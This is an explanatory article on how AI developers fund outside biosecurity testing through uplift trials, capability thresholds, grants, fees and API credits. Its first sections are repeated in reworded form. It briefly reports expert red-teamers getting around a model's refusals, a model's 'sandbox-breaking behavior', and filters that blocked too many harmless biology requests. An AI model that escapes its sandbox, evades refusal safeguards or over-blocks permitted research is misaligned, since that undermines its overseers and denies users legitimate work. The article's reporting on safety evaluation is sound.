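# How AI developers support outside biosecurity tools and evaluations

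## What outside biosecurity work is and why AI developers support it

Outside biosecurity work is research on biological dangers by people who don't work for AI developers but whom the developers pay, give access to models, or both. Some of these people test whether a model such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google DeepMind's Gemini could help someone build a biological weapon. Others build tools that would make an attack harder to carry out or faster to detect. Their findings often appear in a system card, the document where a developer reports its tests of a model at release.

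Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate science and can cause harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, explained in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. So a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous parts of biology and keep the rest. A developer can also tell little about a person from their question about a failed laboratory procedure.

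Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for starting with biology, despite the many other dangers a developer of general-purpose chatbots could address. First, a virus can spread far beyond its initial target, unlike most weapons. Second, cheap DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and ordinary lab equipment have removed some of the material obstacles that once protected people by default, so protection now depends more on attackers lacking know-how. A good enough model might help someone when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, which a website cannot do. Anthropic considers the risk low-probability but high-impact, and its own staff disagree about its size. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on it either.

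Testers most want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it, usually compared with internet search alone. The comparison matters because an alarming answer provides no uplift if a search engine would have produced it. In trials that Anthropic ran, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards (the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop misuse) removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and the gap between the groups' scores is the uplift on that planning task. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that researchers cannot run an experiment in which someone actually builds a bioweapon. Every result in this field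 therefore comes from a substitute task, such as writing a plan.

Evaluations measure a danger, and defensive tools reduce it. Evaluations include knowledge benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring key), agentic tests (tasks that a model carries out over many steps using software tools) and uplift studies like the one above. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization in the United States, makes both. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes its benchmarks and two defensive products. One is a set of training datasets and lists of dangerous topics, which several developers used to filter what their models learn from. The other is an AI tool for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without choosing in advance what to look for. When a detection system flags a suspicious sequence, the tool adds context and passes the most worrying cases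 to human experts.

Paying for evaluations doesn't make anything safer until somebody acts on the results, though company announcements can blur the difference. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI acted on the results. With the outer layer of filters switched off, an early variant of OpenAI's model refused only about 2% of requests in a test concerning DNA synthesis screening, the checks that DNA makers run on orders and customers. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the fix repaired a second line of defense.

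### Who does the work

SecureBio is the nonprofit mentioned most often. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks.

AI developers commission tests from contractors. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to build a private set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), only someone who has tried the procedure would know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

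University researchers can contribute unpublished results, which companies can't buy ready-made. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test built on 21 private experimental results from seven academics. The model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have learned the answers from the open literature.

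Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, do much of the official testing. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI a version close to the launch model and another with reduced refusals. CAISI then worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the models could assist biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in capability over an earlier helpful-only model. Developers supply helpful-only models, which have no trained refusals, so that testers can see what a model can do.

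Startups have entered the field too. The Irish Times names Red Queen Bio, next to SecureBio, among the specialists that AI companies bring in.

These categories overlap. SecureBio, for example, is a nonprofit, but it licenses tests to developers, holds a research contract with CAISI and has a part in another contract for the European Union's AI Office.

### The thresholds that give results consequences

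No one is obliged to act on a high score on a virology test unless a developer has already defined a threshold, a level of capability that requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the September 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but did not reach CB-2.

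OpenAI's equivalents are called High and Critical. They are part of its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 to guide how the company spots progress in capability and plans its response. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, according to system-card wording reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches Critical if it could either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole cycle of making one without human intervention. The two companies' lower thresholds are similar because both concern a beginner and a known danger. Their upper thresholds are also similar, but only OpenAI's includes full automation.

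As of early December 2026, the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic fall between the lower and upper thresholds. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both reach High in biology and chemistry. They reach Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology or chemistry. Anthropic's newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Anthropic again decided that the model does not cross CB-2, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

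OpenAI can treat a model as High without having shown that it is. When it first applied the label to a launch, in the system card for *ChatGPT agent* (2025), it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence and was activating the safeguards anyway. Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic science training, and it took that as reason enough. Crossing the lower threshold on suspicion seems sensible to me only as a precaution, because a false alarm blocks some research, while a miss could do far more harm.

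## What outside biosecurity work is and why AI developers support it

In the AI industry, outside biosecurity work is research on biological danger by people who are not employed by AI developers but receive money, access to models, or both from them. Some of these people test whether a model such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google DeepMind's Gemini could help someone build a biological weapon. Others build tools that would make an attack harder to carry out or quicker to detect. Their findings often appear in a system card, the document that describes a developer's tests of a model at release.

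Biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves legitimate science and can cause harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, explained in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. So a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous parts of biology and keep the rest. Developers also cannot tell much about a person from a question about a failed laboratory procedure.

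Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating on biology among the many risks of general-purpose chatbots. First, a virus can spread far beyond its initial target, unlike most weapons. Second, cheap DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and ordinary lab equipment have removed some of the material obstacles to making a biological weapon, so lack of know-how is now a more important barrier. A good enough model might help someone when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, which a website cannot do. Anthropic still considers the risk low-probability and high-impact, and its own staff debate how large it is. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus either.

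Testers most want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it, usually compared with internet search alone. The comparison matters because an alarming answer adds nothing if a search engine would have produced it. In trials that Anthropic ran, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards (the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop misuse). Biodefense experts graded the plans, and the gap between the groups' scores measured uplift in planning. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that researchers cannot run a test in which someone actually builds a bioweapon. Every result in this field therefore comes from a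 proxy, such as the quality of a written plan.

Outside biosecurity work includes evaluations, which measure a danger, and defensive tools, which reduce it. Evaluations include knowledge benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring key), agentic tests (tasks that a model must carry out over many steps with software tools) and uplift studies like the one above. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization, makes both evaluations and tools. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the organization's benchmarks and two defensive products. One is a collection of datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering a model's training data, which informed the design of several leading models. The other is an AI tool for metagenomic sequencing, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample without choosing in advance what to look for. When a detection system flags suspicious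 sequences, the tool adds context and passes the most worrying ones to human experts.

An evaluation makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI did. With the outer layer of filters switched off, an early variant of OpenAI's model refused only about 2% of requests in a test concerning DNA synthesis screening, the checks that DNA makers run on orders and customers. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the fix strengthened a second line of defense.

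### Who does the work

SecureBio has the widest reach among nonprofits. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks.

AI developers commission tests from contractors. OpenAI, for example, worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to build a private set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), only someone who has tried the procedure would know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

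University researchers can contribute unpublished results, which a model cannot have learned from the open literature. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test built on 21 private experimental results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis.

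Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI a version representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the models could assist biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5, which lacks trained refusals so that testers can see what the model is able to do.

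Startups have entered the field too. The Irish Times lists one, Red Queen Bio, along with SecureBio among the specialists that AI companies bring in.

These categories overlap. SecureBio, for example, is a nonprofit, but it licenses tests to developers, receives grants from their joint industry body, has a research contract with CAISI and participates in another contract for the European Union's AI Office.

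### The thresholds that give results consequences

A high score on a virology test requires action only if the developer has set a threshold, which is a level of capability described in advance and tied to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

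OpenAI's equivalents, High and Critical, belong to its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 as a guide to spotting progress in capability and planning its response. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, according to system-card wording reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it could either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole cycle of making a threat without human intervention. The two companies' lower thresholds are similar because both concern a beginner and a known danger. Their upper thresholds are also similar, although only OpenAI's includes full automation.

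As of early December 2026, both companies' newest flagship models are above the lower threshold and below the upper one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both reach High in biology and chemistry. They reach Critical only in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic decided that this model, like its predecessor, does not cross CB-2.

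OpenAI acknowledged in the system card for *ChatGPT agent* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence the model was High, but it treated the model as High and activated the safeguards anyway. Anthropic reasoned the same way with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic science training. The reasoning is that a false alarm blocks some research, while a miss could do far more harm.

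Judgments about the upper threshold, CB-2, are less certain. In June 2026 Anthropic called its finding that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Two months later, in its *Risk Report* (2026), the company also updated the threshold for novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026) noted that the September decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on labor-intensive human evaluations. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May.

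Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from expert teams who used the model to work on demanding research problems. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have changed it. That complaint seems fair, because a threshold stated in words leaves the developer to decide which score crosses it.

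OpenAI has a similar gap. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the separate sets of tests it now runs for High and Critical biology. Outsiders supply some of the more exploratory work. Turner quotes OpenAI on an evaluation by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated lab work on harmless organisms without human steering. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for what result would be worrying. In another exercise, two leading pandemic scientists tried to get new threat ideas from a version of the model without safeguards and found it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel. OpenAI is still preparing for a model to cross the Critical threshold in biology, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the card that describes four scenarios under development for that event.

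The lower thresholds already have a large effect on scientists' work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to an older model, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic has been loosening the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August because they stopped too many harmless requests, but kept its restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology.

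### Why developers look outside

The first reason was a shortage of people who knew the subject. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with top biosecurity experts who probed its model for harmful biological information. The experts began by defining what kind of information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be, since one harmful-sounding answer is rarely enough. They then tested the model through a secure interface without the public product's monitoring, learned to get around its refusals, and helped turn their knowledge into repeatable tests.

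They found that the model sometimes produced expert-level detail, infrequently in most areas and more often in a few. Anthropic thought the advantage over internet search was probably small but growing fast, and worried that serious risk might arrive in two to three years. Twenty-two months later, it turned on stronger protections for Opus 4. The forecast was about right on capability, but because the protections were a precaution, they don't show whether the danger had arrived. This first round of measurement also contributed to defense, through changes in training and filters on the public model.

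Companies cannot get some kinds of expertise by hiring. Anthropic notes that governments know things developers do not about the plans and intentions of hostile groups, and gives this as a reason for working with CAISI and the UK institute.

Developers also want credibility, since a company that tests its own product has a stake in the result. In 2023, Anthropic called for new, impartial third parties to stand between governments and developers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing time that get a model's best performance) but kept control of its methods and published its own account. It is less clear how independent an evaluator can be when the developer also controls access.

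Developers also support outside work because sharing it lowers costs. Five companies can use one virology test, which makes their scores comparable. The case for sharing is stronger for laboratory studies because they cost more. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take slow and expensive wet-lab experiments. Anthropic's own pilot in 2024 had eight participants, too few to show much. For a larger study of whether AI can bring non-experts up to expert-level lab work, Anthropic shared the sponsorship through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

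Critics of this arrangement can argue that developers should simply not build dangerous capabilities. Developers answer that much of the capability emerges without being sought, because a model trained on papers, books and online discussions learns virology along with everything else, and that the same knowledge makes the model useful to medicine. This is true, but developers can still filter training data, as SecureBio's lists allow. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), attributes that model's relative weakness on the most worrying cyber and biology tasks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

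OpenAI has also deliberately done the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company gave the model extra life-sciences training and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, relying mainly on vetting customers instead. The company treats the model as High but below Critical. However, it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. A successor followed in October, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

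So the critics' reply is strongest against specialized models, whose developers add the extra capability deliberately, and weaker against general ones. One company's restraint also would not stop bad actors from adapting openly available models that had never gone through this kind of testing, a risk Anthropic warned about in 2023. And a developer that filters its training data would still need outside testers to find out whether the filtering worked.

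## How developers pay for outside work

Payments to outside testers vary widely in size and conditions. OpenAI's August 2026 policy grants average about $71,000 in cash. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, gave SecureBio $17.2 million. The conditions matter at least as much as the amounts because they determine who chooses the research question and who may use the results.

### Direct commissions

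In the simplest arrangement, a developer that wants a test finds someone who can build it and pays them. Most of these deals begin in private, but in July 2024 Anthropic published *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, which invited outside organizations to propose tests that Anthropic would fund.

In its request, Anthropic treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and named two abilities worth measuring: helping novices or experts create such weapons, and designing new, more harmful ones. It asked applicants to consider carefully which steps actually hold attackers back, because a model that helps with an easy step adds little danger. It also sought tests of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, and of whether a filter can distinguish truly harmful answers from merely dual-use ones.

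Anthropic's most ambitious wish was for regular uplift studies with thousands of participants. It said it lacked both a supply of motivated volunteers and the software to run such trials easily, and offered to fund work on each. The bioweapon-planning trial described earlier was far smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists groups of eight to ten people, whom Anthropic hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

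Drawing on its own failures, Anthropic also advised applicants to write one to five questions, run a model on them and read the transcripts before building anything large. It warned that when a model had scored highly on a test for dangerous capabilities, experts had usually concluded that the score was no reason to worry. Anthropic thinks the early tests were too easy. Another possible explanation is that a company finds it easy to explain away a bad result on a test it commissioned, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

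Anthropic's staff reviewed proposals as they arrived and chose the winners. The company promised a range of funding options but published no amounts, and it offered grantees regular contact with its specialists. In return, Anthropic would get tests that fitted its own risk thresholds, though the announcement did not say who would own the tests. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted at the time that Anthropic had not made clear how the rest of the industry would benefit.

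Very little about the outcome is public. In a July 2026 account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists launching the initiative among its contributions to technical standards, but names no grantee and no finished test. The company has continued to commission biology tests. *SecureBio*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, credits SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science with helping to build a set of long virology tasks. Those tasks may have started as responses to the 2024 call, or Anthropic may have contacted people it already knew. No public document connects the tasks to the call, so outsiders cannot judge whether the call brought in anyone new.

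Anthropic has since shown that it can be more open. In August 2026 it offered $5 million for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. ICTworks reports that individual grants will typically run from $500,000 to $1.5 million, that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, and that grantees must disclose the funding and release their tests as open source. Biology grants could not require open-source release, because a public collection of dangerous questions might be an information hazard (true information whose spread could help someone do harm) and future models could learn the answers in training. But Anthropic could name its biology grantees and state what it paid them without helping an attacker.

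### Pooled grants

Developers can also pay into a shared fund and let someone else choose what to support. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, created in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives its size as more than $10 million. The contributors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with philanthropic backers including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

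The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. For the opening round, it approached researchers instead of taking applications. It also funded only research on models that were already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule excludes the most urgent question, whether a model is safe to release. Testers need a pre-release checkpoint to study that question, meaning a saved version of the model that they receive before the public does.

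The AI Safety Fund opened a biosecurity call in November 2024, alongside one for cybersecurity. Its request for proposals, *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for up to a year's work. University labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies could apply. Suggested topics included measuring how much models help with biological misuse, assessing the specialized software that biologists use for design, and removing hazardous knowledge from a model so that nobody can recover it. Evaluators scored proposals on criteria including their likely practical effect, the team's record and the plan for handling sensitive findings.

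The fund preferred open-source release and required applicants who wanted to limit access to justify it on grounds of safety or privacy. A company that contributes to the fund therefore gets the savings from sharing described earlier, but no private advantage. In its request, the fund also declared itself independent of its funders and promised that critics of those companies could still win grants.

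More than 100 proposals came in across this call and others on cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, who had received over $5 million between them, or somewhat more than $450,000 each on average. Four of the projects plainly concern biology:

- The California Institute of Technology is working on a threat-detection system called BioSentinel.
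- Faculty AI is automating red-teaming, which means probing a model for dangerous behavior.
- FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, is making benchmarks for AI-designed experiments.
- SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

If those four received sums within the advertised range, biology's share came to between $1.4 million and $2.4 million.

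Earlier money from the fund helped produce SecureBio's virology test and a bacterial benchmark by the consultancy Nemesys Insights, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum and Sentinel Bio are also paying for the large laboratory study mentioned earlier. A board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the study's results, and that review, rather than the sponsors or researchers alone, determines whether and when they are made public.

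Pooled grants have produced things people use, and their terms are far easier to find than those of any private commission. But they are small and slow. Proposals were due on January 20, 2025, and the Forum named the winners almost eleven months later, although some may have received their money well before then. In the meantime, Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, and it has announced no plan to add more.

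The fund is also now less separate from the companies. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, whose founding members provided much of the money, took over managing the fund. The promise of independence was easier to believe when Meridian, an unrelated institute, was in charge, though the change doesn't mean the companies now choose who gets funded.

### Fees for testing a model

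Grants mostly pay for building tests. Developers usually pay a fee to have someone run them when a new model is ready. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to pay every outside assessor in cash, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. It also says that no payment depends on what the assessor finds.

The fee can cover three kinds of work. An outside evaluator may test the model with its own methods, or experts may use it on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helped. Sometimes OpenAI pays for a review of its own work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the company retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations outside the big labs could run such an experiment, so instead of repeating it independently, assessors spent several weeks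 checking the method and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts alongside the post. Under these terms, the assessor either retains a right to use its work for noncommercial research and publication, or OpenAI licenses that right back to the assessor. The second version implies that OpenAI owns the work. In both versions, OpenAI reviews a manuscript before the assessor may publish it. These terms treat the assessor more like a supplier than the AI Safety Fund does, since the fund prefers open release.

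Assessors have different rules about accepting payment from developers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and does other assessments without payment, and it discloses in each public report whether it was paid. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, generally charges a market price. It refuses grants and investments from companies whose models it tests or expects to test, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*.

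An assessor that charges only enough to cover its expenses can't save enough to turn down the next job. Charging the market rate lets it save, but also gives it a stronger financial reason to keep the client.

OpenAI's post and the two assessors' policies don't list prices, so it is hard to say whether the fees are generous. The developer decides when to invite an evaluator and which model the evaluator will see. A fee for testing one release may not pay for the months between releases, when the evaluator has to write harder questions because models can already answer the old ones.

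On a smaller scale, developers pay bounties to people who report flaws in their safeguards. Anthropic does this through the security platform HackerOne.

### Small grants and model credits

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced grants to 14 organizations, chosen from more than 400 applicants. The grants follow from a policy document it published in April. Most have nothing to do with biology. For example, the Tax Foundation is studying how AI could change tax revenue, and Yonsei University is assessing legislative oversight in South Korea. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the projects will run for six months, and the organizations will report on them in 2027.

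One grant went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Its biology team will examine whether organizations in different countries can legally share information about what AI models can do in biology, what the risks are and how to reduce them. It will then design a basic system for sharing that information. Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American (*OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*, 2026) that rules differ between jurisdictions and that the problem exists between labs as well as between countries. The work is worth doing because developers and biosecurity experts need to know what they are allowed to discuss, and no single developer could do it alone.

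The value of these grants is easy to overstate, because the package mixes money with credits. A credit is prepaid use of a company's models through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI committed $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, both across all 14 projects. Dividing each by 14 gives:

- about $71,000 in cash per project
- at most about $71,000 in credits per project

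The program's ceiling is $2 million because the projects share the credits, as OpenAI clearly states and *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) also reports. Scientific American reported instead that each grantee could receive up to $1 million in credits, which would put the ceiling at $14 million for credits and $15 million for the whole program. The amounts per project are only averages, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much NTI received.

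A cash payment of $71,000 might cover one experienced analyst for about six months, depending on salary and overheads. That suits a legal study or a design on paper, but it would cover little laboratory work. The smallest biosecurity grant that the AI Safety Fund advertised was about five times as large.

Credits help when the work consists of running a model many times. An evaluator can use them to repeat a benchmark until the scores stabilize, or to have a model grade thousands of answers. NTI plans to use its credits to tag information so it can analyze more of it in greater depth. For such work, credits are nearly as useful as money if the grantee would have chosen that company's model anyway.

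Credits for free chatbot use don't cover most of the expensive parts of biosecurity research, such as paying virologists to write questions, paying volunteers to take part in a study, and buying lab supplies. For example, SecureBio's detection lab can process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because of the cost of consumables such as flow cells, the disposable parts in which a sequencing machine reads DNA.

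Credits also don't necessarily give safety researchers access to the models they most need. Under a separate Anthropic program for research on rare diseases, grantees may spend their credits on Claude Opus or other generally available models approved for biology, according to Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026). That is sensible for medical research, but a biosecurity evaluator with the same credits would be testing a public product with its filters on, and would need separate permission to use a helpful-only model. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program, which supports trusted developers of biological defenses, is closer to a grant of access.

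Credits can also be spent only with the company that issued them, so an evaluator who wants to compare OpenAI's model with Google's needs cash or a second donor. A dollar of credits probably costs the developer less than a dollar, because the developer is giving up computing time priced at its own retail rate, and unused credits cost it nothing. Anyone comparing grants should therefore count the cash first and treat the credits as a discount on one budget item.

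### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation now gives much larger sums, which are easy to confuse with the company's. The company made the grant to NTI, while the Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, possibly only for its detection work.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with regulators to turn that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Euronews (2025) reports that the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remains the highest decision-making body. The Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the company, and the two boards have almost the same members. The Foundation has its own staff and purpose, but its wealth rises and falls with the value of the company whose risks it is trying to offset.

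*Resilience in the age of AI*, written in 2026 by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, describes an OpenAI Foundation program covering biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. At the time, the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants across those four areas and expected to spend over $1 billion on all its programs in the following year. It has also pledged $25 billion in the years ahead, to be divided between resilience and the life sciences. All of these totals include work outside biosecurity, and the Foundation had not yet said how much of the $130 million would go to biology.

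In biology, the Foundation favors defenses that work against any pathogen, because an attacker with a capable model might not choose a familiar pathogen. It wants to make dangerous expertise and materials harder to get, spot new outbreaks earlier, and improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments. These defenses would help even if every developer's safeguards failed.

OpenAI gets no test results in exchange, though it may well get public credit. It is also unclear what the company gives up, since the Foundation's money does not come out of the company's safety budget. The weakness of this funding is that a fall in OpenAI's value would shrink the endowment behind the $25 billion pledge.

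### Money from outside the industry

Philanthropists funded this field before most developers did, and some still spend more on it. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It expects to spend over $100 million on biosecurity in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2026), about ten times what the AI Safety Fund raised at its founding. Only part of that is for AI, since the budget also covers masks, air filters, policy work and training. Anyone could apply with a proposal of up to 500 words until the call closed on May 11.

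Coefficient Giving has a wish list for AI and biology that includes some work developers have little reason to commission. It wants evaluations convincing enough that a bad result would "unambiguously prompt action", a higher bar than adding another score to a system card. It is also interested in an organization that would regularly check whether a well-resourced group could get past the leading AI companies' safeguards, and in measurements of how fast freely downloadable models are catching up. A developer might pay for a check of its own safeguards, but it is less likely to pay for regular comparisons with other companies in which it could come last.

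The table lists some of these grants by size. The philanthropic figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant page *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* and its entry on FutureHouse.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $18,550 | Public dashboard of models' biology scores |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $37,000 | Measuring how a group of experts scores on its virology test |
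| OpenAI | 14 organizations | About $71,000 each on average, plus credits | Policy projects, including NTI's |
| AI Safety Fund | 11 organizations | Over $450,000 each on average | Safety research, including four biology projects |
| Open Philanthropy | FutureHouse | $2.95 million over two years | Benchmarks for biology research |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $3.43 million | Sequencing and research on detecting pandemics |
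| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $4 million over three years | General support |
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio | $17.2 million | Faster and wider detection |

The AI Safety Fund had supported SecureBio's virology test, and Open Philanthropy then gave $37,000 to measure how well experts do on it when they work together. That small grant helps every developer that uses the test better understand what a high score means, even though they didn't pay for the comparison. The $4 million was general support, which, unlike a fee or a project grant, lets an organization pay its staff between projects and choose its own questions.

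Philanthropy also has gaps, and a field with several kinds of funder can survive one of them changing its priorities. Coefficient Giving, the biggest independent donor, helped pay for SecureBio's earlier work, but it lists detection by metagenomic sequencing outside its core priorities and warns applicants that it is much less likely to fund it. The OpenAI Foundation's grant, which is money linked to a developer, went to this kind of detection.

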